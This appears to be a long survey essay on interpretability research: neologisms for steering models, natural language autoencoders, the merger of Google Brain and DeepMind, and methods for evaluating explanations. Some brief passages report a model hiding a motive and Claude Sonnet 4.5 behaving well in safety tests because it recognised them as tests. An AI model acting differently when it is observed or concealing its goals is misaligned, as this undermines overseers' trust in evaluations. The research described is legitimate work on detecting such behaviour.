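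Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had no part in the training, cutting the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they seem unrelated to the concept for people but have the same effect on models.

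"Lack" is a striking find, but some of the other synonyms probably came from the words the researchers used as starting points for the embeddings. They started the embedding for short answers from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. They started the embedding for frequent use of "like" from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". It is still odd that "precise" closed 48% of the gap for short answers.

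Words are most useful in combination, so the researchers also trained three together: "short", "numerical" (containing more numbers) and "likely" (more probable than a reference answer, according to a Gemini model). They compared the trained words with prompts that included five examples instead. For "likely" alone, the new word succeeded 67% of the time and the examples 28%. For "short" alone, the examples did better, at 92% against 74%. For all three together, the combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with the examples.

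### Will larger models close the gap?

The position paper answers several objections, including the objection that the problem is temporary. Language models have gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing poems and working code, so the overlap between M and H has grown quickly. On this view, more computing power and data will eventually close the gap without any new words.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that people can't reason about why one meaningless word in a prompt completely changes a model's response. They also expect the gap to widen again once machines surpass people, as AlphaGo did at Go, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what only the machines can do.

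Scale seems to help machines learn human concepts. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues defined a concept with ten examples in the prompt, the large model Gemini-2.5-Pro followed it quite well, while the small Gemma fell far short. If that pattern holds, large models will have less need for trained words for human concepts. But scale doesn't help people understand a machine's concepts, and a more capable machine probably has more of them. The objection is therefore convincing when the goal is to control machines, but much less so when the goal is to understand them.

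### Are existing words enough?

Another objection accepts the gap but not the need for new words. The objection is that people often extend their knowledge with longer descriptions that use existing words, so researchers only need methods that turn what is in a model into ordinary language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a description may exist for any concept, but they expect some descriptions to be long and cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and could never form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

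For concepts that people can already describe, plain English does about as well as a new word. Park and colleagues trained two new words on Mistral 7B, another small model, one for answers under 50 words and one for answers suited to schoolchildren. The new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the plain instruction used to generate the training examples closed 94.8%. For the children's answers, the instruction did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%. When they used both new words at once, the score for children's answers fell to 23.4%, a poor result for a method whose appeal is that words can be combined. This was a small student-scale experiment on one graphics processor, and neither concept needed a new word. A fairer test would use concepts that people can't yet describe. "Likely" comes closest, but it was compared with examples rather than an English instruction.

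The main evidence for the objection comes from methods that turn activations into text. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, inserts an activation into a separate prompt written to draw out a description of it. Other researchers trained models to answer questions about activations, but they needed examples whose answers they already knew.

At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this. They use two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector $h$, which takes the place of a token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description $z$ of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and tries to produce $h$ again. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead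 to accurate reconstructions, and corrects the reconstructor at the same time. Nobody has to know what $h$ means. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

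Before this training, the researchers taught both copies to work with summaries of the preceding text, because untrained copies wrote nonsense. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders also reconstruct activations, but from a dictionary of learned vectors that someone has to label afterward. The method described here encodes the activations directly in English.

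Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also showed that the descriptions relate to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When the added change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and usually wrote "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test on a model with a deliberately hidden motive, which automated investigators found in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and less than 3% without them.

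Existing words can therefore carry a good deal of what is in an activation. Three findings keep this from settling the matter:

- The descriptions are sometimes false. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme, and they advise reading for themes that recur across neighboring tokens.
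- A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that he took this mostly as a sign that the training loop worked, and that linear probes classified the same activations better.
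- The descriptions are long. Anthropic puts them at hundreds of tokens per activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a long transcript. This is the verbosity that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim predicted.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers good evidence against a further worry, that the verbalizer just rewrites the text the model is reading. Researchers trained three versions of the same model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The verbalizer gave three different answers for identical text, so it must have used the activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked the model Qwen3-8B about hidden attributes of a text, such as the writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few activations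 than when it read the text itself.

On balance, the objection is right that people can learn a lot about a model in ordinary English. Even the neologism experiments rely on English descriptions to tell people what a new word means. Where the description failed, as with "like", English could still have conveyed the concept with "use the word 'like' often". A new word mainly gives people a short name to reuse once they understand a concept, and researchers have yet to show one that gave people a concept English couldn't convey.

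### Explaining a model through conversation

A reader can ask a language model to rephrase an explanation or to start from what the reader already knows, but can't ask this of a natural language autoencoder. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this ability for interpretability. The other contributors were Neel Nanda, who works in the circuit style, Noah Fiedel and Oyvind Tafjord, all at Google DeepMind. The paper contrasts agentic interpretability with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals. Agentic interpretability is easy to confuse with the study of AI agents that plan and act on their own, the subject of *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026).

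A method counts as agentic interpretability if it has three components:

- Proactive assistance. The model offers clarifications and suggests what to look at next, without waiting for the right question.
- Multi-turn interaction. Understanding builds up over a conversation in which the person can ask again and correct misunderstandings.
- A mutual mental model. The model keeps track of what the user knows and gets wrong, and the user forms a better picture of how the model works.

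The model's picture of the user can be as simple as a record that the user knows nothing about gravitational waves. Kim and colleagues argue that without this picture, the model would have to guess what the user needs or cover everything in a very long answer. They value the person's picture of the machine as a way for people to keep up with systems that are improving quickly.

The uses they propose are hypothetical. A model trained on the whole history of a development project, including its experiments, code changes, failures and discussions, could point researchers to patterns they had missed. A chess tutor could work out what a player already understands, introduce one of the machine's own concepts under a new name, and set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. In what they call "open-model surgery", researchers would switch off or amplify parts of a network while asking it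 to explain what changed, as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during an operation.

They consider the objection that a conversation leaves no record for others to check, whereas a heat map looks the same to everyone. They suggest having the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. That would give others something to criticize, but two users would still get different summaries.

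The harder problem is that models can't reliably explain why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to explain the grammar. They hope a person can work out the reasons with the model by asking probing questions. To check the person's understanding, they propose testing whether he or she can predict the model's behavior on new examples after the conversation. Such checks matter because some of Gemma's synonyms for its new words apparently described the word the researchers had started from instead of the concept they had taught.

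## How Google Brain's researchers joined DeepMind in 2023

Been Kim and Neel Nanda both worked at Google DeepMind when they wrote together about agentic interpretability in 2025. Kim had come from Google Brain and Nanda had joined DeepMind. The two laboratories were separate until April 2023, and each had its own interpretability researchers.

### The announcement

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought the London company in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web. On April 20, 2023, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told employees in the announcement *Google DeepMind* that the Brain team would leave Google Research, Google's broad research division, and combine with DeepMind in a single unit.

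Hassabis became CEO of the new unit. Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Brain, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research and reported to Pichai. His first job was to lead work on a series of multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text. Google Research continued under James Manyika, and its areas included algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI.

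Pichai wrote that merging the two labs into one focused team, backed by Google's computing resources, would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help Google build more capable systems safely and responsibly. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that the work required closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. He announced a Scientific Board to oversee research, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, with members from across the merged organizations. Zoubin Ghahramani joined the research leadership and reported to Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis expected employees to have many questions about what would happen to their teams and said that answers would follow as soon as possible.

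Neither executive's note mentioned interpretability. Pichai's list of the two laboratories' achievements included AlphaGo, TensorFlow and the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), but no method for explaining networks. He knew of one such method, because he had presented TCAV in his 2019 keynote at Google I/O, the company's developer conference, according to Kim's home page. The omission probably means little, because both notes were short and mostly about leadership.

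### Why Google merged them

Reporters put more weight on competition than the executives did. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" over the threat to the search business. The Next Web added that, embarrassingly for Google, ChatGPT uses the transformer, which Google Brain invented. It also described a rivalry between Brain and DeepMind.

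Alba and Love also wrote that people inside the company typically saw DeepMind as a place for ideas that might never have a direct use in Google's products. Alphabet had already begun to bring DeepMind closer in February 2023, when it announced that it would count the lab among its corporate costs instead of its "Other Bets", the investments it expects to have less immediate impact.

Two unnamed people told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would not oversee large teams. Pichai called the new role "elevated". Both descriptions could be accurate, because Dean now reported directly to Pichai but no longer ran Google's research organization.

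The competitive motive is the reporters' interpretation, since neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned OpenAI in his note. It is well supported, as the merger came five months after ChatGPT's release and Dean's first task was to build large models. A year later, in *Building for our AI future*, Pichai credited the merger with helping to speed up Gemini, Google's main family of models. The merger also placed the interpretability researchers in an organization with a commercial model to ship.

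### Who was still at Brain

By 2023, several of Google's earlier interpretability researchers had left. Olah, Carter and Schubert had moved to OpenAI by 2020, and Taly to Fiddler by 2019. Viégas and Wattenberg divided their time between Google and Harvard. By January 2025, Wattenberg was listing Harvard as his affiliation on interpretability research.

Of these researchers' four approaches, only the concept-based one had a leading researcher who was clearly still at Brain. Kim was there in May 2022, according to TWIML AI. She gave her affiliation as Google DeepMind on the 2023 paper about misleading feature visualizations, and by December 2025 she described herself on her home page as a senior staff research scientist there. Google's profile of her "at Brain" is out of date.

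The best description of Kim's group comes from a former intern. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) thanks "Been Kim and the Deep Understanding team" at Google Brain, naming Emily Reif, Robert Geirhos, Zi Wang, Greg Yauney and Blair Bilodeau in particular. Kim's publication list includes papers with four of the five. Reif had written with Kim since at least 2019, including work on how language models arrange words in their activation space. Wang worked with Kim on a type of probe that also estimates its own uncertainty, and Bilodeau worked with her on the impossibility theorems for feature attribution.

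Some of the story has to be pieced together from evidence like this:

- Kim's own move is well documented, because she gave Brain as her employer before the merger and Google DeepMind after it. She didn't have to apply for anything, as far as anyone has said. Brain moved as a whole.
- The move of a whole group is an inference. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis named any interpretability team, and Schut connects the name "Deep Understanding" only with Google Brain. It may have survived the merger or not.
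- Geirhos may have arrived before the merger, since Schut thanks him under Google Brain. She was writing in 2025, though, and could have used the old name for colleagues who had by then changed employers on paper. He was at Google DeepMind later in 2023.
- John Hewitt probably came later. Schut met him at DeepMind, where a different team hosted her, and he gave Google DeepMind as his affiliation on the two neologism papers of 2025. His closeness to Kim's group is clear from what they wrote together, but that doesn't show that he reported to her.

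Kim had also worked with DeepMind researchers before she joined the company, on a study of how AlphaZero comes to represent human chess concepts during training. Her co-authors included Hassabis and the DeepMind researchers Thomas McGrath, Nenad Tomašev and Ulrich Paquet. Schut, Kim and several of the same people then worked on teaching AlphaZero's own concepts to grandmasters, and released that study in 2023. The collaboration began before the merger, though the merger probably made it easier to continue.

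### DeepMind's circuit-style team

DeepMind had its own interpretability team before Brain's researchers arrived. In February 2023 the host of AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on AI risk, introduced Nanda as about to join "the language model interpretability team at DeepMind". McGrath connects this team's work with Kim's. After the chess research, he wrote *Copy Suppression* (2023) with Nanda, Arthur Conmy and two others. The paper is circuit-style work in the sense of *Zoom In*, because it tries to explain everything that a small part of a network does. The part is an attention head, a component of a language model that moves information from one token to another. McGrath later left for Goodfire, an interpretability company.

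Most of the team's expertise seems to have come from outside Google. Nanda recounts in *About Me* that he had worked on language models under Olah at Anthropic, and he was doing independent research when he recorded the podcast. So one of the approaches that Olah had helped to start at Google Brain came back to Google, on the London side, through a competitor.

Conmy, a research engineer on the team, lists a similar history on his home page. He worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, in 2022 and 2023, and in that period helped trace how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, predicts the name that completes a sentence about one person giving something to another. He was also first author of a paper on finding circuits automatically, which the NeurIPS conference selected for special attention in 2023.

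According to Hindustan Times' *How Neel Nanda came to lead a Google DeepMind team*, Nanda expected to remain an individual researcher when he joined, but the person in charge stepped down a few months later and he took over. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he said he wasn't sure he would be good at the job. He was 26 at the time of the interview and had mentored more than 50 junior researchers, seven of whom had jobs at major AI companies. Outside DeepMind, he mentors through MATS, a full-time research program that runs twice a year.

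Conmy calls the group the Language Model Interpretability team, and members have kept using that name for their research updates. Nanda usually calls it the mechanistic interpretability team, but both names appear to refer to the same group.

### How the two groups compare

| | Kim's group | Nanda's team |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory before the merger | Google Brain | DeepMind |
| Name | Deep Understanding (at Brain) | Language Model Interpretability, or mechanistic interpretability |
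| Leader's stated aim | Help people communicate with machine learning models, and study how the models' nature compares with that of people | Reverse engineer the algorithms a trained network has learned, mainly to reduce existential risk from AI |
| Models studied | Image classifiers, AlphaZero, Gemma | Language models, including Gemma and Gemini |
| Where they publish | Machine learning conferences, *PNAS*, conferences on how people use computers | Machine learning conferences, preprints, informal updates on a web forum for alignment researchers |

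The two leaders probably differ most on existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future, and this affects what each would count as success. Kim could consider a project successful if a chess player learned something from it, while Nanda would want to know whether it made a dangerous system easier to catch. The difference is one of emphasis, though. Kim also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper on testing models for dangerous abilities, with 20 others.

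The table leaves out team sizes because the evidence for them is rough. Schut names five people besides Kim, but some of them may have been visitors too, since Schut was an intern. A June 2026 paper by Nanda's team and another group has fourteen authors from the two groups combined. Nanda's team is probably larger than Kim's, but I have little confidence in that.

The reporting lines are also unclear below the top level. In 2023 Kavukcuoglu was in charge of research, and both groups presumably came under him or Hassabis. Nanda's team seems to belong to the safety side of the organization, since he and Conmy contributed to *An approach to technical AGI safety and security* (2025), whose first author, Rohin Shah, also advised the June 2026 paper. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) I know of no similar evidence about where Kim's group belongs.

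The two groups have studied more similar models since 2023. Kim's earlier work mostly concerned image classifiers, but the neologism experiments used Gemma, which Nanda's team also studies. Nanda's team has trained and publicly released sparse autoencoders for Gemma 3. If the groups disagree about whether a new word or an internal feature explains more, they could now test it on the same network.

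A third group is the People + AI Research team, which Viégas and Wattenberg co-founded. Google Research's profile of Asma Ghandeharioun, who introduced Patchscopes and has written several papers with Kim, lists the team as part of Google DeepMind. The team may have moved there with Brain in 2023 or in a second reorganization a year later.

### What they have written together

The clearest example of the two groups working together is the 2025 paper on agentic interpretability, which Kim and Hewitt wrote with Nanda and two other colleagues.

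The paper reads partly as an agreement about how to divide the work. Kim and colleagues recommend conversation for teaching people what a model knows and for helping society live with such systems. For auditing a model that might be deceiving its users, they think methods that examine its internals may be a better fit, because conversation depends on a cooperative model and can miss important behavior. They also write that the new approach does not devalue older ones and could use them as components. The paper, which Nanda co-wrote, therefore isn't evidence that he had given up on inspecting networks or that Kim thought talking to them was enough.

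This is fairly weak evidence of close collaboration, since the paper contains proposals but no experiments and appeared more than two years after the merger. McGrath also links the groups, having written with Kim on chess and with Nanda on attention heads, but those were separate projects. Kim and Geirhos published their criticism of feature visualization, a standard tool of circuit-style research, at the ICML conference in 2024, so working for the same company evidently didn't require the researchers to agree. The groups may talk constantly and publish separately, which co-author lists would not show.

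Geography may be part of the explanation. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Brain was based at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and that researchers from the two laboratories kept working on separate continents after 2023. People familiar with the matter said that this complicated decisions and frustrated researchers in both places. They were talking about Google's AI work as a whole, so it is a guess that the distance held back interpretability research.

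### Changes since the merger

In April 2024 Pichai announced that the teams building models in Google Research would also join Google DeepMind. Google Research's Responsible AI teams would move with them, to be closer to where the company builds its models. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Google's central Trust and Safety group. Responsible AI had stayed with Google Research in the 2023 reorganization, so researchers who worked on explaining models for fairness or accountability may have arrived a year after Kim did.

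Nanda's team then turned from complete reverse engineering toward work that it can check on current models, as Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the executives who had carried out the merger were changing jobs on August 5, 2026. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took charge of the unit, including its frontier research and the Gemini models. Dean left Google after 27 years to start a public benefit corporation with Sanjay Ghemawat, another longtime Google engineer, and Google became a founding investor. As in 2023, the notes to employees didn't mention interpretability.

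These changes moved the center of Google's AI work toward California, where Kavukcuoglu had relocated earlier in the year. Google told reporters that London remained an important hub. Nanda is in London, so his team is now farther from the unit's leadership than it was under Hassabis. Nobody has said publicly that this affects the team's work.

Both groups' leaders, Kim and Nanda, appear to have stayed at Google DeepMind. Kim was there in December 2025 and has probably remained, although several of the company's senior researchers left in 2026. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* described Nanda as the company's head of interpretability. He was disputing a claim by Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who had since joined Goodfire, that most units in a language model have one main job.

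## How should an explanation be judged?

Google's researchers never settled on one standard for a good explanation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan judged a method by whether it met their axioms. Olah and his colleagues wanted claims about a network that an experiment could prove wrong. Kim started from the person who has to understand the explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a person can understand, which makes any test without people a proxy for one with them.

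### When a system needs explaining

Doshi-Velez and Kim think many systems need no explanation. An ad server's mistakes do little harm, and aircraft collision avoidance has a long enough record that people trust it. People need an explanation when they can't fully specify what they want from a system, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. A bank may want a fair loan model without being able to list every kind of unfairness. A clinical system may be very good at choosing treatments that lower cholesterol, but its designers may not have accounted for whether patients will stick to them.

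Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers who are unsure of a missile's position can include a margin of error in their calculations. Nobody can put a margin of error on a form of discrimination that nobody has thought of, but someone reading an explanation might notice it.

This reasoning also implies that explanations are hard to test, because a formula for a good explanation is itself a specification and may leave out the things that made an explanation necessary.

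### One retinal classifier at three levels

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests into three levels. Suppose a hospital has a network that grades diabetic eye disease, like the one in the TCAV paper, and wants to know whether heat maps would help its doctors.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation by having real users do the real task. For example, eye doctors would grade patients' photographs. Some would see only the network's grade along with each photograph, and others would see the grade and a heat map. The researchers would count how many of the network's mistakes each group caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a comparison with explanations written by people, so another group would get a colleague's notes. Researchers can shorten the task if the doctors have little time.

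Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations by having people do a simplified task. Lay people who can't grade a retina can still look at a photograph with its heat map and predict the network's grade. That grade doesn't have to be correct, because the test measures how well they understand the network. Researchers could also ask them what would have to change in the photograph for the network to lower its grade, or which of two explanations is better. The TCAV team ran a test of this kind, in which workers with saliency maps picked the more important concept 52% of the time.

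Functionally-grounded evaluation requires no experiments with people. A program might compute how much of the heat map falls on lesions that doctors have outlined, or how much accuracy the network loses without the highlighted pixels. These tests need few resources, and anyone can repeat them. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of explanation, but also accept them when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

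They wanted results at each level to inform the others. They proposed a large table with a row for every real task and a column for every method, in which each cell would record how well the method helped with the task. Patterns in the table might show which tasks have similar needs. For example, a doctor at a bedside and a moderator reviewing a post both have to decide one case quickly, while a scientist exploring a large dataset may have days. They admitted that the table would be expensive, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

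### Removing pixels and training again

Many functionally-grounded tests remove a heat map's highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests because the altered pictures are unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to fix this at Google Brain, with Kim as a co-author. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), has three steps:

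1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the method under examination.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.

The further accuracy falls, the better the method is supposed to have found the pixels that matter. Removing random pixels serves as a control.

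A ResNet-50 classifier labeled 76.7% of ImageNet photos correctly. In the control, which removed a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network still reached 63.5%. So most of the drop without retraining happened because the altered photos were unlike those the network had been trained on, not because information was missing.

Three popular methods, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, did worse than random removal on all three image collections and at every percentage removed. None of them beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad also did worse than random removal. Only two variants did far better than random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

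A "worse than random" score is weaker evidence against a method than it sounds because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is not the one that the heat map explained. Neighboring pixels also carry much the same information, so if a method removes scattered pixels, a new network can learn from the ones next to them, even if the original network relied on the missing ones. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the others spread their removals over the image.

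Later work supports this reading. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos. With integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, did slightly better than the paper's own method, which roughly caught up once its maps were smoothed, even though smoothing adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps. ROAR is therefore decent evidence about which pixels a new network can do without, but only weakly indicates which ones the original network used.

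### Can people find a fault?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in networks and checked whether feature attributions exposed them. For one fault, they pasted every bird in the training photos onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network distinguished empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

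They first compared the heat maps with an ideal map, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1. The results depended heavily on the choice of proxy. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best on ROAR, scored 0.06 and 0.08, the lowest of 15 methods, against an ideal map that gave the whole background equal credit. Against a second ideal map, which weighted the background by each method's own scores for an empty scene, the same two methods scored 0.89 and 0.98, the highest of the 15.

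Then 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of dogs with the network's predictions and one kind of heat map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
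| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants firmly rejected the network with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its answers were wrong. Their opinions of the network that relied on backgrounds varied widely. Most noticed that its heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound network's. People know what dogs look like, so this study can't show how they would use heat maps in a field where they can't judge the answers themselves.

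In practice, people rarely know which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this case. They added a misleading cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, $j$. A network counted as faulty only if the cue reliably changed its answer:

$$P\big[\text{answer with the cue} = j \;\big|\; \text{answer without the cue} \neq j\big] > 0.85$$

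A sound network had to stay below 0.1 for every cue and class. The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. They warned one of two groups about possible misleading cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad, TCAV, a ranking of training images by their influence on the prediction, or no explanation.

| Explanation | Sound network, not warned | Sound network, warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
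|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Among people without a warning, each explanation lowered the faulty network's median from 4 to 3, so the explanations may have made them a little more cautious, but not enough to reject it.

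The automatic measures in the same study suggest a reason. On x-rays of hands, SmoothGrad maps highlighted the hospital tag when the network relied on it (0.66 similarity to the correct map), but also, to a lesser degree, when it didn't (0.53). Someone who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't be sure that the network relied on it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms. Neither method reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

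*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score methods on unknown cues and argues that some explanations may reveal them after all. Both findings could be right, because people may not notice the trace a cue leaves in an explanation.

The levels agreed quite well in the 2022 study and less well in the 2020 one, where most maps reflected the backgrounds but the people reading them were still unsure. Neither study reached the application-grounded level, because the medical images were tested only with automatic measures and the people judged dog classifiers.

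The results of tests with people also depend on what the researchers measure. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations with placebo explanations and with no explanation. Useful explanations significantly improved people's scores on the task, but if the researchers had only surveyed people's opinions, they might have concluded that the placebos were just as good. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews studies in which some explanations made people rely more on a system even when it was wrong, and in which individual explanations helped no more than showing the system's confidence.

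### Judging by what a method achieves

In early 2024, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was trying to improve sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many internal features. The team judged them by how well they reconstructed those activations in an interpretable way. Nanda later said he hadn't learned much in those months. The team then turned to proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen to track a goal that researchers can't test yet. These showed that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected, but that simpler tools such as linear probes did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

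Nanda's proxy tasks stand in for a result, not for the quality of an explanation as Doshi-Velez and Kim's formal proxies do. His favorite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognized them as tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations. This seemed to stop the model from recognizing the tests.

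A method can succeed at such a task without anyone understanding the model better. That may be enough for Nanda's aim of making AI safer, but not for Kim's aim of helping people learn from machines.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, broadly supports the team's approach but warns about Goodhart's law. The more people optimize a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it stands for. The smoothed heat maps on ROAR are an example. Using several tasks and replacing them before anyone has optimized hard for one would reduce the risk.

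### When the listener shapes the explanation

A conversational explanation is harder to test than a heat map because each person's replies affect what the model says next. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". People also differ in background and in how they like to learn, and small changes in wording can change a model's answers considerably. All of this makes it hard to repeat an experiment or isolate one variable's effect. Functionally-grounded tests are poorly suited to these explanations because there is little to test without a person.

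They suggest different tests for different aims:

- If the aim is to improve the model, researchers change it according to what the conversation revealed and check whether its outputs score better on the property they care about. Other behavior should stay roughly the same, so they can't simply substitute a better model.
- If the aim is to learn one of the model's concepts, researchers check whether the person can predict the model's behavior on new examples. When the model's own answers aren't available for comparison, they can measure performance on a real task, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

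I think the problem is more manageable than its name implies. Teachers also adapt to their students, and researchers can still assign students to teachers at random and give everyone the same exam afterward. One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples is a system that gives homework hints, and researchers evaluate it by students' later test scores. A study of varied conversations needs more participants, but it can still have a control group.

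Kim and colleagues also propose using language models instead of human users during development, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Machine-only synonyms such as "lack" are a reason for caution, since a language model could appear to understand an explanation that means nothing to people.

### How often researchers test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database for papers on explainable AI and found 18,254. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those had tested an explanation with people, or 0.7% of the total. That share is probably far too low, because they didn't check papers that lacked those terms. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had tested with users.

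Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11% of the papers and new methods in 77%, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the model does. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. For leading conferences, a share of papers with user studies between 10% and 20% is therefore more believable than 0.7%, though it's still low for a field that aims to help people understand.

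The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used these methods. About 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share said explanations had helped them significantly. The second figure may be inflated, since people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to respond.

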